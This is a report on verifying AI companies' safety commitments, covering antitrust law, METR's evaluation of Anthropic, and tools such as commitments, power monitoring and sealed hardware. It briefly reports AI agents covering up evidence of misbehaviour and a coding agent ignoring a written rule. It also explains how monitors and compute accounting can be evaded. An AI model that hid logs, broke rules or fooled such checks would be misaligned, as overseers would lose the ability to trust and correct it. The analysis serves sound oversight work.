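The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement to win, and public praise for the same essay may not count as one. Musk said at the time that research was unlikely to slow, and Anthropic and Google both released new models within the next two months. American law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for regulation, which weakens the argument from the July statement. But even a weak case can make companies cautious, because the proposed class could include millions of people and successful plaintiffs in such cases can recover three times their losses.

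### A waiver, guidance or neither

In his September essay, Amodei had asked the American government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman welcomed federal safety standards but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting safety work.

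Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, in November 2026 opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators gave similar guidance on computer security in 2014, when the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise competition concerns. Companies could then share such information with more confidence, though price-fixing remained illegal.

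The best argument for an exemption is that guidance does not bind private plaintiffs. Regulators can promise not to sue, and the White House can give companies permission to meet, as it did in the autumn, but subscribers can still sue. Only Congress can reliably prevent that. But the companies that would benefit from an exemption already dominate the market, and a loosely written one could protect an agreement to delay products for profit.

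Altman and Amodei may both be right, because they have different activities in mind. The Forum's members have exchanged information about vulnerabilities since March 2025 without an exemption from competition law, which also doesn't stop a company from publishing information about its own incidents. A joint limit on the pace of development is much closer to an agreement to restrict output. Guidance is probably enough for sharing information, but a joint limit needs either a law that imposes it or an exemption that covers it.

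### Passing information through an intermediary

Companies can reduce the legal risk by sending sensitive figures to a neutral organisation, which passes on only totals, averages or old data. Suppose four developers report the share of computing power they use for safety, and the organisation announces an average of 8%. A developer that uses 6% can work out that the other three average about 8.7%, but not which of them uses the most.

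This protection is weak in an industry with so few companies. With two contributors, each can calculate the other's figure. With four, the last company's figure can be calculated once the other three publish theirs, and Anthropic has already published its own. American regulators issued guidelines for health care in 1996 and withdrew them in 2023. The guidelines treated surveys of prices and wages as safe if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and at least five organisations contributed to each figure, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it. The four companies in the lawsuit would fall short of the five-organisation minimum.

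A warning about a break-in is no longer useful after three months, though a figure for safety spending still is. OpenAI took 83 days to notify Australia, almost as long as that old rule required. Reports of incidents and vulnerabilities should therefore be shared immediately, with commercial details removed, while an intermediary holds back measures of progress.

An intermediary could also help with the assurance problem. Each developer could tell it privately whether it was willing to delay a model, and the intermediary would make an announcement only if all of them were. An intermediary makes exchanging data safer, but this arrangement would organise a joint delay, and a court can find an illegal agreement even when competitors communicate only through a third party.

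### Trade secrets and hazardous details

Companies also withhold information that competition law would let them publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed from it most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said the details were commercially sensitive and might have given others "a roadmap" for going faster.

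A company may withhold safety evidence because it is commercially valuable or because publishing it would be dangerous. Both reasons can be true, but danger is a convenient justification for a company that already has a commercial reason to withhold the evidence. Readers who can't see the evidence can't tell which reason applies. It would help if the company labeled each omission as commercial or hazardous and let someone with no stake in the business check the labels.

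Some information is dangerous to share even when it has no commercial value. A working jailbreak for a biology classifier helps developers who need to block it, but it also helps people who want to use it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore plans to distribute some safety tools only through private channels. Australian officials faced a similar problem in September, when they worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready.

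Computer security has a well-tested way of disclosing flaws. A researcher who finds one tells the software's maker first and publishes later, often after 90 days, so that the maker has time to fix the flaw and a reason to hurry. A developer could do the same with a dangerous jailbreak by telling other developers at once and the public after a fixed period. Developers may never fully fix some jailbreaks, though, and the public reports on those should describe the weakness but leave out the working prompt.

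## What can evaluators and auditors inside a company establish?

Outside evaluators and auditors working inside a company can read evidence it won't publish and report whether that evidence supports the company's claims. An evaluator studies a model or a risk, for instance by examining how much AI speeds up the company's research. An auditor checks whether a control the company has described is operating, for instance whether anyone used a new Claude model for capabilities research during Anthropic's 14-day wait.

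An audit can show that a company followed its safety rules without showing that the rules are adequate. Even if nobody broke the 14-day rule, an evaluator would still have to find out whether 14 days is long enough to discover a dangerous flaw. Conversely, an evaluator can err by concluding that the risk is low because the company monitors its agents, without checking that the monitoring works.

METR has done both kinds of work. In the spring of 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. METR's *Updates* reports that this exercise found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out by an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and published in October, also found several. These exercises were close to audits. They also reveal what the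 monitoring misses, which Anthropic's figure of 100% monitoring coverage does not.

An auditor who can't read every record has to take a sample. If a share *r* of jobs breaks a rule and the auditor checks *n* jobs at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

If one job in 1,000 breaks the rule, an auditor who samples 300 jobs has only a 26% chance of finding a violation, and would need to sample about 3,000 for a 95% chance. These figures hold only if the auditor picks the jobs and the records are complete. METR warned in October that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so an auditor should also check whether the agents can edit their own logs.

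### What each level of access reveals

Public figures alone can support some conclusions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate, which assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose. Even if the estimate is right, a company whose researchers each produce twice as much doesn't necessarily improve its models twice as fast.

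More access lets an evaluator replace some of these assumptions with evidence:

| What the outsider gets | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures | A rough trend | Unreleased models, and figures the company left out |
| The public interface | How a released model behaves | Abilities that safeguards hide, and how the company uses its models |
| Written answers to questions | Conditions that could make a test misleading | False answers, and questions nobody thought to ask |
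| A private risk report | Gaps in the company's reasoning, and differences from the public version | Errors in the underlying data |
| Internal models and their written reasoning | What unreleased models can do and how they go about it | Whether staff follow the company's rules |
| Internal data and staff interviews | Trends inside the company and their likely causes | Records the company declines to provide |
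| Access like an employee's | Problems that nobody had thought to ask about | Anything staff keep out of shared systems |

When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist", and METR (2025) reported that the answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. This form of access takes little effort, but it works only if the company answers truthfully.

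A private report can show more uncertainty than the public version. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

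METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models is low. Somebody who had only the public report could not have known that Anthropic had doubts about its own figure.

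### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether some bottleneck would stop it. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

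Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training computation and efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code changes, and records of its spending on running AI agents. Two of its researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for the study. METR also interviewed staff about 15 times. METR and Anthropic had agreed on a wide scope for the interviews that excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused to provide relevant data in a few cases.

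The unreleased models provided some of the most useful evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. METR placed each on a timeline by the date most employees could use it. METR did not ask for or get a chance to try these models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project supported the project's estimate of a doubling in speed (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. The clearest public evidence is Anthropic's capabilities index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

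That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier results, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A sceptic could therefore accept all the published scores and still think the acceleration was small. METR's judgement also rests on evidence that the sceptic can't see.

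METR reached its view of AI's share of the speed-up partly by elimination. It is confident that training computation was not growing faster than before. It thinks causes other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. METR's figure of about 80% for AI's share in October 2026 is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

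The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people voted quickly with emoji.

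Individual staff can become 12 times as fast while the company becomes only about twice as fast. Suppose a project used to take ten days, with five days of staff work and five days of waiting for a training run. If staff now do their part 12 times as fast, the project takes about 5.4 days, so the company finishes it about 1.8 times as fast.

METR's finding about bottlenecks matters most for the future and is one of its least certain. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

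METR says its main estimate could be too low if recent signs of even faster growth continue, or because the index has sometimes understated models' real-world effects. The estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like a large acceleration.

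### Who controls the published evidence?

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the public version, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on that information. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted the public version heavily.

Other engagements in 2026 had different terms:

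| Work | What METR saw | The company's power over publication | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Internal models, their raw reasoning and other non-public evidence | Approval of any non-public evidence, but no editorial control | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it |
| Review of the section on misalignment in Anthropic's risk report, October | The internal version of the risk report | A veto over publication, and the right to redact any part | Nothing |
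| Study of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, November | Internal data and interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the key evidence |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and the summary reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* give the terms of the pilot. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives the terms of the October review.

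Anthropic had the most power over the October review and removed nothing from it, probably because a review of a written argument contains fewer secrets than a study of how the company trains its models. A veto is still the worst of these terms for the public, because people may never learn that a vetoed report existed, while readers of a redacted report know that something is missing.

In a passage that Brinsa quotes, METR acknowledges that readers of the November study must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust that METR weighed the evidence well, which is harder to judge from outside than whether it reported a single decisive number honestly.

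An evaluator can at least check a company's reasons for redacting evidence. In a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found the labels mostly appropriate, though one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It judged that publishing the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. METR could not have reached the same conclusion about the November study, because the missing evidence there was central.

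A second independent group could read the full November report and say publicly whether it agrees with METR. This would test METR's judgement without giving competitors the details that Anthropic wants to protect. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's stronger proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the information. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the study.

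### Access like an employee's

The access that Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 would let an evaluator see evidence without requesting each piece. METR could ask for staff surveys because it knew they would be relevant. An evaluator who reads internal discussions every day might also notice managers repeatedly approving exceptions to a safety rule, which no outsider would have known to ask about.

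The METR reports published that autumn are not a good test of this promise. Jurkovic and colleagues' review appeared more than five weeks after Amodei's essay but relied entirely on a document Anthropic had written. METR had begun the review before Anthropic announced the new access, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future. The larger study also began before the announcement. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described the study as separate from the embedded evaluators.

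Even in that study, METR had less access than an employee would, since Anthropic could refuse requests and had put some interview topics off limits. The access was still better than METR had expected, so it was probably close to the best that outsiders had obtained by then.

In November, OpenAI promised four outside organisations "deep access", a looser standard than employee-like access. Mowshowitz summed up his view in the title of his commentary, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Both companies could answer such doubts by publishing how many evaluators they have admitted, which internal systems the evaluators can open, and how many requests the companies have refused.

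Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, because each additional evaluator could leak secrets or have them stolen. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR still had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

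This is a good argument against letting evaluators copy a model's weights, but a much weaker one for keeping them out of safety meetings or away from the records of a 14-day wait, because those are far less useful to a thief.

### Who pays, who chooses and what follows a bad finding

METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. Donors fund it, and in the six months to August 2026 they committed about $71 million. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

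METR's dependence on companies for access is probably a greater threat to its independence than its need for money. Donations can pay for researchers, but only Anthropic can provide Anthropic's internal data. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may not be invited back, and one that knows this may soften its findings without being asked. A company can also invite only the evaluators it expects to be sympathetic. It could reduce both problems by committing to several years of access in advance and letting someone else, such as a government institute, choose the evaluator.

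METR's record is somewhat reassuring. In May, it published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which objected to the small sample and wording of a staff survey and argued that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took into account changes that Anthropic was expected to make to the report, but kept these criticisms. Anthropic still continued to give METR access, including for the much larger study that autumn.

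But the criticism did not oblige Anthropic to do anything. The same was true in November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after METR published its study. METR's work may have influenced the change to Anthropic's stock market filing the next day, but nothing in the published terms allowed METR to delay the release.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank supervisors?

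Amodei has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside large banks. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks, and many of these examiners have long worked in the banks' offices. They read internal reports, question managers and check samples of loans, so they do the work of both evaluators and auditors.

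The resemblance in daily work is real, but the two arrangements differ in almost everything else:

| | METR at Anthropic in 2026 | Examiners at a large American bank |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic invited METR | A government agency |
| Who pays | Donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | The agency, often from fees that banks must pay |
| Can the company withhold records? | Yes | Generally not |
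| What the public learns | The main conclusions and some of the evidence | Very little, apart from formal enforcement action |
| What follows a bad finding | Anthropic decides | The agency can order changes, fine the bank or restrict its business |

Banks help pay for their own supervision, which suggests that company money need not destroy an evaluator's independence. A bank can't stop paying because it dislikes a finding, and it can't hire a friendlier agency instead. An AI company could pay into a common fund on similar terms.

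Bank examiners publish far less than METR did, because the law keeps most of their findings confidential. The public can accept this secrecy more easily because the examiners can act on what they find. In 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its management, and did not lift the limit until 2025. METR had no such power over Anthropic, so publishing was its main way of influencing the company, but Anthropic controlled much of what METR could publish.

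Banking also shows that access and legal power are not enough if supervisors hesitate to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they had found. People who work in a company's offices for years can also come to see things as its managers do. A 2009 report commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and written by David Beim, a finance professor, found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

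American law bars senior bank examiners from taking a job at a bank they recently supervised until one year after they leave the regulator. Contracts with embedded AI evaluators could include the same rule and require them to rotate between companies, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

Bank examiners can also compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum. No contract can give an AI evaluator an equivalent standard, because AI companies and governments still dispute which level of capability is dangerous. An embedded evaluator can avoid part of that dispute by checking promises that are already specific, such as the 14-day wait. Where there is no specific promise to check, the evaluator's judgement would need legal force, like that of bank supervisors, who can act when they judge that a bank's managers are not controlling its risks.

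## Can compliance be checked without trusting the company?

An evaluator who checks Anthropic's 14-day wait has to start from records that Anthropic keeps. Verification requires evidence that would expose a broken promise even if the company tried to hide it. Each kind of interim measure amounts to a claim, and keeping or breaking it usually leaves a trace somewhere:

| Measure | Claim to check | Trace | Who could see the trace |
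|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in training | No large training run took place between two dates | Power use, and records from chips and networks | The company, its cloud provider, and anyone with a meter on the power supply |
| Waiting period | Nobody used the new model for research for 14 days | Records of which model each server ran, and for what | The company, and an auditor with access to the logs |
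| Limit on perplexity | The base model predicts text no better than an agreed score | The weights and their score on a test text | Anyone who can run the base model |
| Precautionary safeguards | Classifiers screen every conversation they should | Server settings and blocked requests | Anyone, for public models, but only the company for internal ones |
| Joint evaluation | The tested model is the one that customers get | Fingerprints of the two sets of weights | The developer, and testers if it lets them compare |
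| Information exchange | The company reported every serious incident on time | Dated messages, and logs at the company and the victim | The recipient, for incidents that the company reports |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators got the access they were promised | A list of requests and refusals | The evaluators |
| Government requirements | A report to a regulator is accurate and complete | The records behind the report | The company, and a regulator with the power to demand them |

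Most of these traces are inside the company. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next pretraining run or will see the run start. Outsiders' best reason to believe in the delay is that Anthropic also mentioned one in its stock market filing, where a false statement could bring legal penalties.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nuclear inspectors check whether a country's declarations are both correct and complete. Likewise, an AI company's log is correct if every job in it is what the company says it is, and complete if no job is missing. Completeness is usually much harder to check.

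### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets a company prove later that it hasn't changed a file, without revealing the file now. The company runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. The company publishes the fingerprint now and reveals the file later. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint from the file and check that it matches the published one.

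To cheat, the company would need two files with the same fingerprint, one to show and one to keep. Finding such a pair would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any existing computer could make.

A rival could still work out a short secret from its fingerprint by guessing. If a company committed to a loss figure between 0.000 and 0.999, a rival could compute the fingerprints of all 1,000 possible values and see which one matched. The company prevents this by adding a long random number to the file before fingerprinting it, and revealing that number along with the file.

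A company can also commit to a log of a million jobs and later reveal only a few of them. It computes a fingerprint for each job, then a fingerprint for each pair of fingerprints, and repeats the pairing until only one remains, which it publishes. To prove that a job was in the log, it reveals the job and about 20 fingerprints, one for each round of pairing needed to reduce a million fingerprints to one.

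A commitment proves that a file has not changed since the company published its fingerprint, but not that the file was accurate or that it was the only one. A company could commit to ten different logs and reveal only the most flattering, so it should have to number its commitments and open any that an auditor asks for. At one gigabyte per second, computing the fingerprint of one terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes. Commitments are also the most mature of these tools, since programmers have used fingerprints for decades to check that software arrived unaltered.

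### Accounts of computing use

A computing account works like a financial one, in that declared jobs and idle time should add up to everything the chips could have done. The number of operations in a training run is

$$C = n \times s \times u \times t$$

where *n* is the number of chips, *s* is each chip's top speed, *u* is the share of that speed it achieves, and *t* is the time. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of top speed, it performs about 10^25 operations in 30 days. Even at full speed it could not reach 10^26, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws, in that time. An inspector who knew the number and type of chips could therefore rule out such a run without seeing any model.

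The chips themselves could supply the records. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would sign certificates stating how much computation they had done, whether it was for training, and what was in the training data. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that the tamper-resistant monitoring software this would require does not exist yet. Inspectors could also tap the network between chips, which constantly exchange data during large training runs.

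An inspector can own a power meter and keep the operator away from it, but the meter is a poor guide to how much computation took place. The energy each operation uses depends on things the operator controls, such as the number format and the clock speed. Suppose a company declares 100 operations, each of which could honestly use between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy. The inspector has to accept a total of up to 120 units. If the company does the declared work with 80 units, it has 40 left, enough to run 80 hidden operations unnoticed if each uses 0.5 units.

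Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a power reading alone might not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the declared capacity of a machine using NVIDIA's A100 chips. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. That is a worst case, but they also found a schedule that would hide at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. The upper bound fell to 0.059 times capacity if the inspector could re-run the declared work and impose the strictest conditions in the study. For a cluster that can perform 10^26 operations a month, that still allows about 6 × 10^24 hidden operations a month.

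Power use is a better guide to what kind of work is running. When thousands of chips train one model, they all calculate and then all exchange results, roughly once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for this pattern that needs only two readings a second from a meter on the whole facility. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

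Of the eight disguises tested, only varying the amount of work in each step enormously defeated the detector. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, models trained this way needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same loss. The results are encouraging because pretraining lasts much longer than a day, but the power data were simulated. Other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

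*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a related method on real hardware. A probe clamped to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detector learned only the current patterns of declared work, such as answering users' requests or sitting idle, and flagged anything that didn't match. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 hidden training episodes on a test day, typically within three seconds.

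The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, probes on 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. An inspector could investigate only when many chips triggered alarms together, since a large training run needs thousands of chips at once.

A more serious weakness is that the inspector records normal work on the operator's own machines. If the operator secretly trains during that recording, the detector learns to accept training as normal. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of declared work made it miss one type of hidden training completely. Testing the detector on known training would not expose this, because Kimpson found that the detector still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training.

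Meters are cheap and don't slow the chips down, but all of this is still at the research stage. Meters also can't detect computers that the inspector doesn't know about. A company could keep accurate records for one data centre while running a second under another name.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that runs a known program on data its operator cannot read, and can prove which program it ran. The proof, called attestation, has four steps:

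1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the list.
3. The outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of software they have already inspected. They also check that the report contains a random number they have just sent, which shows that it isn't an old one.
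4. The outsider sends encrypted data. The chip decrypts it only inside the sealed part, with a temporary key that it destroys at the end.

According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), confidential computing on Blackwell systems protects the main processor, the AI chips and the connections between them.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant prototype. The prototype ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, inside a sealed machine with one NVIDIA H100 chip. Google could not read the questions, and the evaluators from AVERI, an independent auditing institute, could not copy the weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own secret questions in the same way. The prototype was a large step beyond a 2024 trial of the idea, in which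 OpenMined, Britain's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic used only GPT-2 and five rows of test data.

Google still controlled much of the pilot. It owned the model and the cloud service, and its services signed and checked the attestation report. AVERI accepted the arrangement even though some of the code that ran the model was proprietary and it could not inspect all of it. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and plan to work on them.

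Sealing a run adds little computing overhead on suitable chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cites measurements of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Trask and colleagues report less than 5%, a figure from NVIDIA's 2023 material rather than from their pilot. An earlier prototype, *Attestable Audits* (2025), ran a compressed Llama 3 on ordinary processors with much higher overhead, and predicted that a version for AI chips might take about five times as long as an unsealed run. In the Gemini pilot, computing was no longer the main obstacle, and legal agreements and code review took more effort.

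Sealed hardware proves which program ran on which data, provided that the manufacturer is honest and nobody has tampered with the chip. The second condition is hard to guarantee when the company under inspection houses the machine. According to the survey, recent designs give up some resistance to physical attack for speed. Using a data centre that neither party owns would help. The parties could also repeat a test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that faking the result would require compromising every manufacturer's chip, but then a single compromised chip could leak confidential information.

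### Re-running samples of logged work

An auditor can check a company's training log by repeating parts of the training. The company saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, records the data and settings it used in between, and commits to the whole log. The auditor then picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the copy saved at the start of each one, and compares the result with the copy saved at the end. The company must commit before the auditor chooses, or it could prepare only the intervals it knows the auditor will check.

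If the log has 1,000 intervals and the auditor repeats ten, the check takes about 1% of the computation used in the original training. Ten checks have a 94% chance of finding a problem if the company falsified a quarter of the log, but only a 10% chance if it falsified one interval in 100. The auditor also has to allow for rounding differences, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results.

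The auditor needs only a little trustworthy hardware to repeat part of the calculations. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a sealed processor that sends the heavy calculations to older, unsealed AI chips and recomputes a random part of them. The design is meant to prove that training protected private data, but it could also check other claims about training.

Re-running the declared work shows that it is correct, but not that the company declared all of its work. A company could also leave out computation used to produce its training data, by having a powerful model on an undeclared computer write excellent training examples and then declaring only the small run that learned from them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes special processors that issue a receipt for each job, lists this as an open problem.

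### Checking a reported perplexity score

Infocom, a Greek technology outlet, reports that outsiders cannot currently verify OpenAI's perplexity figures because they come from the company's internal code. Microsoft's result on the same code doesn't confirm them, since Microsoft tested its own model. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also acknowledges that it held back only a small amount of text for testing.

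With the tools above, a government institute could check a score as follows:

1. On the day pretraining ends, the company publishes a fingerprint of the base model's weights.
2. The institute collects text written after that date and keeps it secret. The model cannot have trained on text that did not yet exist.
3. Both sides inspect a short program that runs the model on the text and calculates the score.
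4. They start the program on a sealed machine in a neutral data centre and check its attestation report.
5. The company uploads the weights and the institute uploads the text. The program stops if the weights don't match the published fingerprint.
6. The program releases only the score and then erases everything.

The score should be in bits per byte, so that it doesn't depend on the company's tokenizer. If a token averages four bytes, a loss of 0.70 nats per token is about 0.25 bits per byte.

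The test needs little text. Suppose the error on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5. To measure the average to within about 0.002, enough to tell 0.70 from 0.71, the institute needs (1.5/0.002)², or about 560,000 tokens, roughly the length of four novels. A real test would need more, because errors on neighbouring tokens are correlated.

This procedure proves that a particular set of weights got a particular score on unseen text. It can't show that these weights are the best the company has. Under a limit on perplexity, the company would want a worse score, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks it could easily get one. A sealed machine would accurately score a base model that the company had deliberately made worse. Code that the institute couldn't inspect could also add small errors to the predictions. Trask and colleagues propose restricting hidden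 code to an approved list of mathematical operations, which would stop it from leaking the questions but not from calculating inaccurately.

An auditor could make this kind of cheating harder by linking the base model to the product. The company would commit to the weights of the finished model too, and the auditor would re-run samples of the reinforcement learning that turned the base model into the finished one. The sealed test would also use the same code that serves customers, which the company doesn't want to weaken. A better base model could still exist on an undeclared computer, so this check also needs an account of the company's computing.

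The computation would cost very little. Model size is a bigger obstacle. The pilot used one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended their method to clusters of machines.

### Checking a 14-day ban on research use

Anthropic's waiting period is a promise about how people and agents use a model, so the auditor needs to know which model each job used. The check could work like this:

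1. When training ends, Anthropic gives the auditor fingerprints of the final weights and of the last few saved versions.
2. Anthropic runs its models on sealed servers with open-source software. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes such a server, which computes a fingerprint of the weights it loads and adds it to the signed attestation report. The auditor learns which model is running without receiving a copy.
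3. For every job, Anthropic logs the time, the fingerprint, the amount of computing, the team and the stated purpose. It commits to the log each day.
4. After 14 days, the auditor lists the jobs that used the new model and checks that the computing in the log adds up to the total for the cluster.
5. An evaluator reads a random sample of those jobs and judges whether each one was exempt safety work.

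The simplest way to cheat is to use the new model and record an old one, and the fingerprints catch this. But changing a single number in the weights changes their fingerprint, so the servers should run only weights on a registered list. Anthropic would have to explain where each new entry came from.

Capabilities research relabelled as safety research is much harder to catch. Suppose staff ran 2,000 jobs on the new model as safety research, and 100 of them were really capabilities research. An evaluator who read 60 jobs at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 100. If the evaluator recognised only half of such jobs, the chance of catching one would fall to 78%, and the evaluator would have to read about 120 jobs to get back to 95%. No cryptographic tool can decide whether stopping a model from cheating on programming tasks counts as safety work. This is why Amodei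 calls embedded evaluators the key step for making such promises verifiable.

Researchers can also reuse the new model's ideas without the log recording it. If the model suggests a better training method during a genuine safety job, a researcher can remember the method and try it with an older model the next day.

Anthropic could make the check easier by blocking access to the new weights instead of only forbidding their use. Tech Trenches describes a coding agent that twice ignored a written rule, and argues that only restrictions built into software are reliable. If the key that unlocks the new weights were limited to a few safety teams, the auditor could check one access list and read a few dozen jobs. Sealed servers and fingerprints already exist, so the main costs would be adapting Anthropic's systems to use them and paying evaluators to read the jobs.

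### Why is a total stop easier to verify than a capability limit?

An inspector can verify a halt to large training runs without understanding the models. These runs need thousands of chips and a lot of power for weeks, and one clear sign of a run is enough to show a breach, much as one seismic signal can reveal a nuclear test. To verify a limit on capability, however, the inspector needs access to the model, a test that both sides accept, and confidence that the testers brought out the model's best performance.

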